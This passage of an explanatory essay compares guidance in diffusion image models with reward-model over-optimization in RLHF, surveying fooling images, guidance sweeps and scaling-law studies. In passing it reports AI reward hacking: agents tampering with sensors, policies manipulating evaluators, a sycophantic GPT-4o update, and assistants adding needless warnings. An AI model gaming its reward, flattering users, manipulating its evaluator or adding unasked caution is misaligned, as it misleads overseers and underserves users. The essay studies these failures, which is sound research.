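| Guidance scale | Tilted distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

Both samplers produce more concentrated distributions than the formula specifies. At high guidance scales, the DDPM variance is about half the target's (one sentence in the paper gives it as twice, but the paper's formulas imply half), and the DDIM variance shrinks exponentially as the scale increases. In a second counterexample with two separate clusters, guidance also shifts the centre of the distribution, and DDIM makes the distribution lopsided.

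So the guidance scale is only a nominal measure of pressure. Bradley and Nakkiran show that, in the limit of very small steps, guided DDPM alternates between denoising toward the label and nudging the picture toward a tilted version of the current noisy distribution. At guidance scale s, the tilt has strength 2s − 1, so a scale of 3 gives a tilt of strength 5. Their proof doesn't cover DDIM, the more widely used sampler. The counterexamples are also one-dimensional, while pictures have many dimensions. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) cites later work by Pavasovic and colleagues in which, as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, guidance recovers the ordinary distribution for the label, with no extra tilt.

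Bradley and Nakkiran suggest that guidance might improve pictures because the tilted target is better than the original one, or because guidance keeps the sampler in regions where the network has learned to denoise accurately. They think both probably happen. To the extent that the second explains the improvement, good guided pictures show a sampler recovering from its own errors, and they provide less evidence about whether a prior can safely limit optimization toward a score.

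*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates a standard method for sampling exactly from the tilted distribution. The method draws an output from the prior and keeps it with probability exp(s × [r(x) − r_max]), where r_max is the highest possible score. In the three-outcome example at a pressure of 2, this keeps only about one draw in 48 billion. Mattar and Freedman instead run many guided samples side by side, weight each one to correct for the sampler's errors, and periodically copy the ones with high weights. Their method becomes exact as the number of samples grows, but they tested it only on bell curves and small images of handwritten digits.

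A trained policy misses its optimum for different reasons. Korbak and colleagues note that no setting of the network's weights may be able to represent the tilted distribution. The policy also learns only from outputs it has produced. At a pressure of 3, the optimal policy in the example produces the exploit 99% of the time, but a training run that starts from the reference policy would need about 10 trillion draws to produce it once. The run would probably settle on good outputs, with a mean true value near 5 instead of −9.9. Classifier guidance can move toward an exploit that the prior would almost never produce, because it follows the slope of the score.

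That makes real training safer than the formula suggests, but only while the exploit stays isolated. If milder versions of it score slightly higher than good outputs, training will find those first and make them common, and each one will make the next easier to find. A developer who relies on training to miss the optimum then needs the run to be short or the series of milder versions to have a gap.

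## Turning up the pressure on images

In the three-output example, true value collapses at a pressure of about 2.5, but the numbers are invented. Researchers have measured the same tradeoff on real image networks. In earlier experiments, they searched for high-scoring pictures and strengthened the prior step by step. In later ones, they kept a strong learned prior and raised the guidance scale. Most of this work dates from 2014 to 2022. Today's generators make much better pictures, but guidance still works the same way.

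### A score with no prior

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence, with nothing in the objective to keep the pictures ordinary. One of the two networks they tested classified handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. The other, AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong 42.6% of the time. Their main search method was an evolutionary algorithm, which changes pictures at random and keeps a change when it raises the classifier's confidence in some class.

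For digits, the search took at most 50 rounds to find pictures in every class that looked like static but that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed individual pixels, AlexNet's median confidence after 20,000 rounds was only 21.6%, although it passed 99% in 45 classes. When the algorithm built *fooling images* from mathematical functions that favour symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7% for real photographs that it labels correctly.

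People couldn't tell what the pictures showed, though many contained some features of the class. A "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and a "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier needs only the features that separate one class from the others. The region it assigns to a class can therefore be far larger than the area the class's training examples occupy, and a picture deep inside that region can score very high without resembling any of them. Cannell meant the same weakness when he said that a discriminator learns only boundaries.

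They also tried to repair the classifiers by putting the fooling images in a class of their own and retraining. For the digit network, the search still found new fooling images 15 versions later. Retraining worked better on AlexNet, where the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network had learned to spot a style of picture, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, which people had bred with the same kind of functions, into the fooling class. When they averaged the confidence of three different networks instead, the search still reached 90% in 231 classes. Networks trained on the same photographs share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

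These results support Soares's reply to Grace. A network that sorts photographs fairly well can give its highest scores to unrecognizable pictures, and even a crude search finds them. As a remedy, the paper proposed discounting a classifier's confidence in any picture to which a model of ordinary pictures assigns low probability, but in 2014 no such model could handle ImageNet.

### From smoothness penalties to a learned generator

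Researchers first tried simple priors written by hand. The 2014 paper includes an example in which the search followed the slope of the classifier's confidence. Without a penalty, the search reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable pictures. Shrinking each picture by 1% toward the average ImageNet picture at every step made the results more recognizable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

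Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put these methods into a single update rule. At each step, the program changes the picture x as follows:

new x = x + ε₁ × ∇ ln p(x) + ε₂ × ∇ ln p(y|x) + random noise of size ε₃

The symbol ∇ stands for the small change to the picture that raises the quantity after it fastest.

- The prior term, with weight ε₁, moves the picture toward ordinary pictures of any kind.
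- The condition term, with weight ε₂, moves it toward higher classifier confidence in the label y.
- The noise term, with size ε₃, lets the program wander to different pictures instead of settling on one.

If the steps are small and ε₃² equals 2ε₁, the rule samples from the tilted distribution with pressure ε₂/ε₁. With less noise, it behaves more like a search for that distribution's peak.

The unrestrained search has ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0. Shrinking toward the average picture amounts to a bell-curve prior centred on that average. This prior measures only how far a picture is from the average, so it gives a photograph and static of the same overall contrast the same score. Other hand-made priors are little better. Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and jitter shifts the picture slightly between steps. Each captures one property of photographs, such as smoothness,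 but still lets the search produce pictures that lack all the others.

The 2016 paper replaced these rules with a learned prior. It trained a network to clean up noisy pictures and used the difference between the cleaned picture and the noisy one as an estimate of ∇ ln p(x). Diffusion models rely on the same idea. When the paper applied its method directly to pixels, the pictures grew blurry and barely changed over hundreds of steps.

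Searching over codes, the lists of numbers that a generator network turns into pictures, worked better. This generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the features AlexNet extracts from them, so most codes produce something that looks like a photograph, and the search avoids most static. An earlier method that relied on the generator and a simple bell-curve prior over codes made realistic pictures, but it returned nearly the same one every time. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of a flower on a green background. These pictures resembled the nine real photographs that most strongly activated the classifier's cardoon unit, rather than a random selection of cardoon photographs.

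A learned prior over the codes restored much of the variety. To find the best value for the prior's weight, ε₁, Nguyen and colleagues fixed ε₂ at 1 and varied ε₁ for the class "planetarium". When ε₁ was zero, the program stayed on one picture. When it was small, the program moved from one planetarium to another. When it was too large, the prior outweighed the label and the program drifted among generic scenes. The team chose 10⁻⁵.

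The best noise setting was 10⁻¹⁷, which is almost none, so the method was much closer to searching for the peak than to sampling. It is therefore useful evidence about planners that look for a single best option. A good enough prior kept the images recognizable even with almost no noise, at least over the usual 200 steps.

The generated pictures were still not as good as photographs. A separate classifier, Google's Inception network, identified the intended class in 59.6% of them, compared with 76.1% of real pictures. Generated pictures of the same class were also more alike, with an average similarity between pairs of 0.23 on a standard index, compared with 0.10 for real pictures.

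Fooling images came back when the team replaced the classifier with a captioning network. Some pictures were unrecognizable even though the requested caption scored highly. The generator was the same, so the change of scorer was probably responsible, and the paper says one possible cause is that the captioning network is "easily fooled". A learned prior can therefore keep images recognizable when the search uses one score but not when it uses another.

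### Measuring quality and variety

The guidance experiments used four measures. All of them compare sets of pictures, and none involves a person looking at the pictures.

*Inception Score* (IS) is high when the Inception classifier gives one label a high probability for each picture and the set covers many classes. To calculate it, researchers take the KL divergence of each picture's label probabilities from the average over the whole set, average these divergences, and take the exponential. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000. The score ignores variety within a class, so a generator that made only one perfect picture per class would get the maximum.

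*Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares generated pictures with real ones using features from the same network. Lower scores are better. With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The full version does this for many features and accounts for their correlations. A generator whose pictures all look good can still do badly on FID if they vary too little.

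*Precision* measures realism as the fraction of generated pictures that fall within the region occupied by real ones. *Recall* measures coverage as the fraction of real pictures that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

Dhariwal and Nichol describe these measures as imperfect proxies for human judgement. The measures are still better checks than the guiding classifier's confidence, because the sampler doesn't optimize them directly.

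### Published guidance sweeps

An ordinary diffusion step draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve with mean μ and variance Σ, both of which come from the network. Classifier guidance shifts the mean:

next x is drawn from N(μ + s × Σ × ∇ ln p(y|x), Σ)

Like the 2016 rule, this one has a term for the prior (the mean μ), one for the label (the added slope), and one that sets the noise (Σ). The shift is largest in the early steps, when the network is least certain about the picture. The strength of the guidance doesn't change the amount of noise in each step.

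*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* gives an example of too little pressure, in which a classifier guided a model trained without labels toward the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi". At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the desired classes about 50% confidence, but the pictures didn't look like those classes. At a scale of 10, its confidence was close to 100% and the pictures showed corgis.

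They also measured whole sets of 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures. The pressure column below shows optimization strength on the common scale, where a model that already takes the label as input starts at 1.

| Model | Guidance scale | Pressure s | FID (lower is better) | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
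| Trained without labels | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Takes the label as input | none | 1 | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Takes the label as input | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Takes the label as input | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The two rows with a pressure of 1 have the same target in theory, but their FIDs are 33.03 and 10.94. With a learned classifier and a real sampler, the formula is a poor guide to how much pressure a given scale applies.

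For the model that takes labels, recall is best with no guidance, FID at a scale of 1, and IS and precision at a scale of 10. In a finer sweep at 128 × 128 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol found that recall fell smoothly above a scale of 1 while precision and IS rose. FID was best at an intermediate scale because it depends on both realism and coverage. They also compared some guided pictures with the most similar training pictures and found no copies, so the lost variety did not come from memorization.

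*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* reports a more detailed sweep of the method that needs no separate classifier. Each step uses the network's prediction with the label, plus w times the difference between that prediction and the one without the label. The guidance scale is 1 + w. Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 pictures at each setting. The table gives some of their results for two picture sizes.

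| Guidance scale | FID, 64 × 64 | IS, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | IS, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID is best at a scale of 1.1 for the small pictures and 1.3 for the larger ones, while IS keeps rising to the highest scale in the sweep. (The paper's tables show FID rising past the best setting, although one sentence in the text describes it as falling as guidance increases.) Guidance improves FID only over a narrow range. At scales of 1.2 and above for the small pictures, and 2 and above for the larger ones, FID is worse than with no guidance.

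Between guidance scales of 1.3 and 5, the IS of the larger pictures rises from 158 to 421, while their FID gets almost nine times worse. This looks like over-optimization if IS is the proxy score and FID the better measure. Strong classifier guidance at 256 × 256 reached an IS of 284, higher than the 210 that the 2016 paper reported for real ImageNet pictures of the same size. The two papers computed IS separately, so the comparison is rough, but strongly guided pictures seem easier to classify than real ones.

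### Why weak guidance helps and strong guidance distorts

A perfect model of labelled photographs would have the best possible FID without guidance, because its pictures would already match the distribution of real ones, and any guidance would worsen that match. When weak guidance improves FID, it must therefore be correcting errors in the network or the sampler, which was one of Bradley and Nakkiran's two explanations. The guidance scale that gives the best FID shows how much correction a particular network needs, and a better prior might need none.

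Later work supports this reading. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) replaced the unlabeled prediction with one from a smaller, less-trained version of the same model. Both versions received the label, so the difference between their predictions pointed mainly away from the weaker model's mistakes rather than toward a more obvious example of the class. Image quality improved without the usual loss of variety. A KL penalty toward a reference policy has no obvious equivalent of this error correction.

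Bradley and Nakkiran's one-number "picture" shows how strong guidance causes distortion. In that example, pictures with label c are centred on c with a standard deviation of 1, and all pictures together are centred on zero. At guidance scale s, the mean of the tilted distribution is 2sc/(s + 1). For a label of c = 2:

| Guidance scale | Mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 |
| No limit | 4 |

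Guidance makes the pictures more alike, as the variances given earlier showed. It also moves them away from the overall average, toward whatever distinguishes the label. If the number measured how orange a picture of a starfish is, strong guidance would produce starfish that are all very orange. But in this example, even unlimited guidance moves the mean no further than 4, two standard deviations from the label's ordinary mean. About one in 44 ordinary pictures with that label is more extreme.

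Ho and Salimans saw something similar in generated images. At a scale of 4, their samples had noticeably saturated colours but still recognizable subjects. They also note that a trained network's two predictions need not correspond to any consistent classifier, so a real system lacks the guarantee that limits the toy example.

### Better scores and better timing

Guidance with a separate classifier resembles the search for fooling images, because both use a classifier's gradients to raise its confidence. Ho and Salimans asked whether this guidance improved FID and IS only by attacking classifiers. Their method uses no classifier gradients and produces the same tradeoff, so such attacks can't be the whole explanation.

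Errors in the classifier still matter. *Generative Models*, the 2026 overview, attributes the higher quality of classifier-free guidance to a weakness of classifiers, which can ignore most of a picture and still predict its label. The model behind classifier-free guidance has to account for the whole picture. The overview reports that classifier-free guidance also reduces variety as it gets stronger.

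Another approach is to train a classifier that is harder to fool. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used adversarial training, which trains the classifier partly on pictures altered to mislead it. Following the slope of such a classifier tends to change a picture in ways that also make sense to people. The robust classifier improved FID over ordinary classifier guidance. Human raters also clearly preferred its pictures when they compared pairs made from the same label and random starting point. Evidently, the ordinary classifier's errors had been lowering quality even in pictures that were still recognizable.

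The effect of guidance also depends on when it is applied. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) found that guidance hurts in the noisiest steps, helps in the middle and is largely unnecessary at the end. Restricting it to the middle improved the best FID on 512 × 512 ImageNet images from 1.81 to 1.40. A single number for optimization pressure doesn't capture this difference, since two samplers with the same guidance scale can apply it at different stages and get different results.

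### Three kinds of failure and what they would mean for behaviour

"Too much optimization" covers three different failures in these experiments, and only one of them resembles the loss of value that Yudkowsky feared.

**Unrecognizable images.** A fooling image scores very high but contains almost nothing of what the score was supposed to measure. The equivalent in behaviour is an agent that earns high reward while achieving nothing its designers wanted, such as Jenner and Treutlein's AI that tampers with every sensor. In the image experiments, fooling images appeared when there was no prior, when the prior was crude, and when a learned prior was paired with an easily fooled captioner. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could strengthen classifier guidance tenfold without producing such images.

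This is partly because the classifier's confidence can't exceed 100%, which leaves a fooling image little room to outscore a good picture. Suppose a good picture of a corgi gets 90% confidence and a fooling image gets 99.99%. At a pressure of 10, the tilt multiplies the odds of the fooling image against the good picture by (0.9999/0.9)¹⁰, which is only about 3. If the fooling image is a million times rarer under the prior, it doesn't overtake the good picture until the pressure reaches about 130. A reward model without that ceiling can give an exploit a much larger advantage, so the absence of fooling images in guided diffusion is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears.

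The set of pictures may **lose variety** even when each picture is fine. In the sweep with separate classifiers, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.32 as precision rose from 0.69 to 0.88. Similarly, an assistant might give the same sound suggestion to everyone who asks for a business idea. This is a real harm, and Ho and Salimans warn that it could be worse for groups that the data already underrepresents, but no single user gets a worthless answer.

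Losing variety is closer to what Yudkowsky fears when one agent makes a long series of choices for everyone. Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom that finds something good and repeats it forever. Within a single future, variety is part of what makes the future valuable, as a nose is part of a face, and repeating the best moment removes it. Independently generated images can't show this problem because they don't make up a single future that someone has to live in.

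The oversaturated pictures exaggerate their distinguishing features but are still recognizable. Similarly, an assistant trained to be polite might apologize in every paragraph, and one trained to be careful might attach warnings to a harmless recipe. Such behaviour is annoying and sometimes harmful, but most of what people wanted is still there, and users can see what is wrong and complain.

These failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. A developer can spot a fooling image at a glance and garish colours from a few samples. Lost variety doesn't show in any single picture, so the developer has to compare many outputs with a broad set of real examples. The order may be different for an agent's behaviour, since excessive apologies are easier to notice than tampered sensors.

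## Turning up the pressure on language models

None of the image sweeps included human ratings of individual pictures' quality. In experiments on language models, people rate the responses, or a second model does so in their place. To detect over-optimization, researchers optimize responses harder and harder against a proxy score and rate them with a judge that was not used in the optimization.

### People compare the summaries

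In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), using the usual RLHF steps, including a KL penalty. This worked well at moderate pressure. Labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples.

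The team then trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers' preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until higher predictions went with worse summaries.

One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats, or about 5.2 nats per token over a 48-token summary. It typically made each token it wrote about 180 times as likely as the reference policy did.

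The team's reward models did well on ordinary tests. The largest agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time on news articles, which were not in its training data, and labelers agreed with each other only slightly more often (66.9%). But it favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the new version higher in less than two-thirds of cases, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

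The paper also shows that other scores become less accurate on optimized text. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF model. The log-probability of a summary under the imitation-trained models, which measures how typical it is, also did no better than chance on the RLHF summaries, so typicality does not reliably identify the better summary among those that already score well.

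### A gold model in place of people

Drawing smooth curves takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. (The first author is the Leo Gao who was debating Cannell that same month.) The experiment had four steps.

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stands in for people, and its score counts as true value.
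2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scores higher as better. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from those labels. These are the proxies.
4. The team optimizes a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and the gold model scores the results.

They optimized either by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs, or by *best-of-n*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. In one example from the paper, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

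| Responses drawn | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is selected at 10 draws, but a worse one replaces it at 30. The gold score is erratic here because this is only one question, and averages over many questions are much smoother. The gold model also wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge.

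### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is convenient because, in a simple case, the average score rises linearly with d. If scores under the reference policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting at pressure s raises the average score by sσ² and produces a KL divergence of s²σ²/2 nats, so the gain is σ√2 × d.

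For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. The chosen response sits at quantile u of the proxy scores with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

The gold score R fits a different formula for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

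(The paper calls the coefficients α and β, but they are renamed a and b here because β already stands for the KL penalty.) Each method has its own a and b. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·e^(a/b − 1).

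The paper plots its coefficients without printing their values, so the ones in this example are invented. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48, where d = e² ≈ 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55 nats. If b is 0.3 instead, the peak falls to 0.82, at d = e ≈ 2.7 and about 7.4 nats. A developer who believed b was 0.2 when it was 0.3 would train to 55 nats and end with a gold score of 7.4 × (0.6 − 0.3 × 2) = 0, which is no better than the starting policy.

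A developer who does know the peak has more room for error. Dividing each formula by its peak value removes the coefficients:

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 9 | −300% | −30% |

This decline is gentler than in the three-output example, where tripling the KL divergence turned mean true value negative. At three times the KL divergence where the gain peaks, the reinforcement learning formula still gives 78% of the peak gain. One likely reason is that the measured curves average over many prompts, and the errors that training exploits don't become dominant on all of them at once.

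Larger proxies have a smaller *b*, so their gold scores peak later and higher. In reinforcement learning, *a* barely changes with the proxy's size. More training data also helps, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If a proxy equals true value plus independent random noise, optimizing it partly selects for responses whose noise happens to be high. When value and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, half of each point gained on the proxy is a gain in true value. This kind of noise affects a by slowing the gold score's rise, but it can't make the score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike any it learned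 from, and they link these errors to b. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The KL divergence at the peak doesn't carry over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. Nathan Lambert estimates about ten times as much in *Lecture 9* of a course based on his RLHF textbook. Some of that KL comes from changes that affect neither score. Conversely, Gao and colleagues warn that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL.

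### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop training early

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but the same gold score. The penalty also made the policy settle at a lower KL, so they conclude that its effect on the gold score is "akin to early stopping". In their setup, a developer who stopped an unpenalized run at 10 nats would get the same gold score as one who chose a penalty that made the policy settle there.

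The higher proxy score is expected, because at any given KL divergence the tilted distribution has the highest average proxy score that any policy can reach. But the derivation doesn't involve true value. In this experiment, the extra proxy score brought no increase in gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. A developer who judged the runs by proxy score would think the penalized policy was better.

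The penalty controls how far along the curve training goes, but it does not improve the curve. It is still useful as a safeguard, because without it KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer who stopped late could overshoot the peak badly. With a strong enough penalty, the policy levels off by itself. Either way, the developer has to know where the peak is.

In the LessWrong discussion of leogao's post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the team said they were less confident in this result than in their other findings. They had simply seen the gold curves overlap, and had seen the same in other environments, but not with every choice of training settings. A commenter argued that the equivalence must fail for a very accurate proxy, because a higher proxy score would then mean a higher gold score. The "unpenalized" runs were also partly restrained,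 because their training algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself.

In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert claims the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence, but he cites no experiment for this. Gao and colleagues have better evidence, though it comes mainly from one policy size and one proxy size, so the question remains open for current models.

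### What a gold model can't show

A gold model makes the experiment practical by assuming away part of the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) added in the conference version of their paper that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Both models have the same architecture and may share mistakes, as the image classifiers trained on the same photographs did. If both overrate confident nonsense, the gold score keeps rising while the text gets worse.

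The setup also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Leogao suggests in a post that most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective plausibly lies in this gap. Jenner and Treutlein's tampered sensors are an example of the gap.

The experiment also didn't include a policy that deliberately manipulates its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas may fail for models that can. Today's agents are far more capable than a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 2022.

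Another check splits the human data instead of using a gold model. Anthropic, an AI company, trained two reward models on separate halves of its comparisons, optimized a policy against one and scored it with both. As Lambert describes it, improvements stopped carrying over to the second model after about 150,000 training samples. This method detects errors specific to one half of the data, but it misses mistakes common to most labelers because they appear in both halves.

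According to Lambert, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model endorsed almost anything users said. It did well in offline tests, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers noticed that it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it, then withdrew it three days later.

### Direct methods, selection and more data

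Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference methods, the best known of which is DPO, train the policy on the comparisons themselves, but they still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the output to a human-written answer, so it too relied on a model as judge. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have worsened it. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), reports that DPO can over-optimize before completing one pass through its training data.

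Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed policy. They applied best-of-n to these responses and, separately, reweighted them to approximate the tilted distribution.

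Their theory treats the true values of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Beyond roughly ln(pM) nats, further optimization has nothing left to gain from the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that limit by only ln 500, or about 6 nats.

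In the experiments, the peak gold score rose in line with √(ln M) for both optimization methods. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, though ln M explained almost as much, at 99.0%. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

These results support setting the KL budget according to the amount of data, but they are weak evidence about exploits. In the proof's model, an ideal proxy is an unbiased estimate of value, so true value levels off under harder optimization but never falls. The experiments also stayed at low pressure. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8 nats, and matching the 250 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' policy would take about e²⁵¹ draws. Selecting among samples therefore can't practically reach the pressure that training can, and it would almost never turn up an exploit as rare as the one in the three-output example. Aouad and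 colleagues trained no policy and used no human raters.

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can also extend the useful range. If a and b stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that k rounds would multiply the peak gold score by k, though they doubted that this could continue indefinitely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimization, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

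The evidence on larger policies is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews later work and cites a direct-method result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. It also cites research in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards. The first two findings concern small models writing single responses, so they are weak evidence that capable agents will be safe.

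### How the text curves compare with the image measures

The text results confirm that moderate optimization pressure can work with a learned model of human preferences, as it does with images. But the image metric with the most similar curve measures something different.

| Text measure | Image measure with a similar curve | Image measure with a similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Inception Score | Guiding classifier's confidence |
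| Gold score or labelers' preference | FID | Precision, roughly |
| Variety of responses | Recall | Recall |

The gold score and FID both improve and then get worse, but much of FID's worsening under strong guidance comes from lost variety. The gold score rates one response at a time, so when it falls, the responses themselves are worse. Precision is the closest image equivalent of the gold score, and in Dhariwal and Nichol's sweep it was highest at the strongest guidance setting.

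Neither text curve measures variety, so a policy that gave everyone the same excellent answer would get a high gold score. Gao's team said on LessWrong that the entropy of responses typically falls throughout training, but they had no entropy curve to compare with the gold score.

Strong guidance mostly produced images that were individually recognizable but too alike or too garish. Strong optimization of text against a reward model produced responses that people, or a model used in their place, rated as worse. One reason for the difference may be that a classifier's confidence has an upper limit, while a reward model's score usually doesn't. Another possible reason is that a long text gives training many small choices to push in the same wrong direction. The image sweeps are therefore better evidence that a good range exists than that overshooting it does little harm.

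## Systems where guidance and reinforcement learning meet

Systems that combine guidance with reinforcement learning come closest to a direct test of the analogy. Developers fine-tune image generators on a reward, and robotics researchers use guided diffusion to choose actions. In the robotics experiments, a simulator determines whether the agent succeeded, which is a more reliable check than a second learned model.

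### Image generators trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning can treat a diffusion model as a policy. Each denoising step is an action, and the reward depends on the finished image. In *When Anchors Shift the Target*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) name DDPO and DPOK as early methods of this kind and Flow-GRPO as a later extension to newer generators. DPOK also keeps the model close to a frozen copy of the original, as RLHF does.

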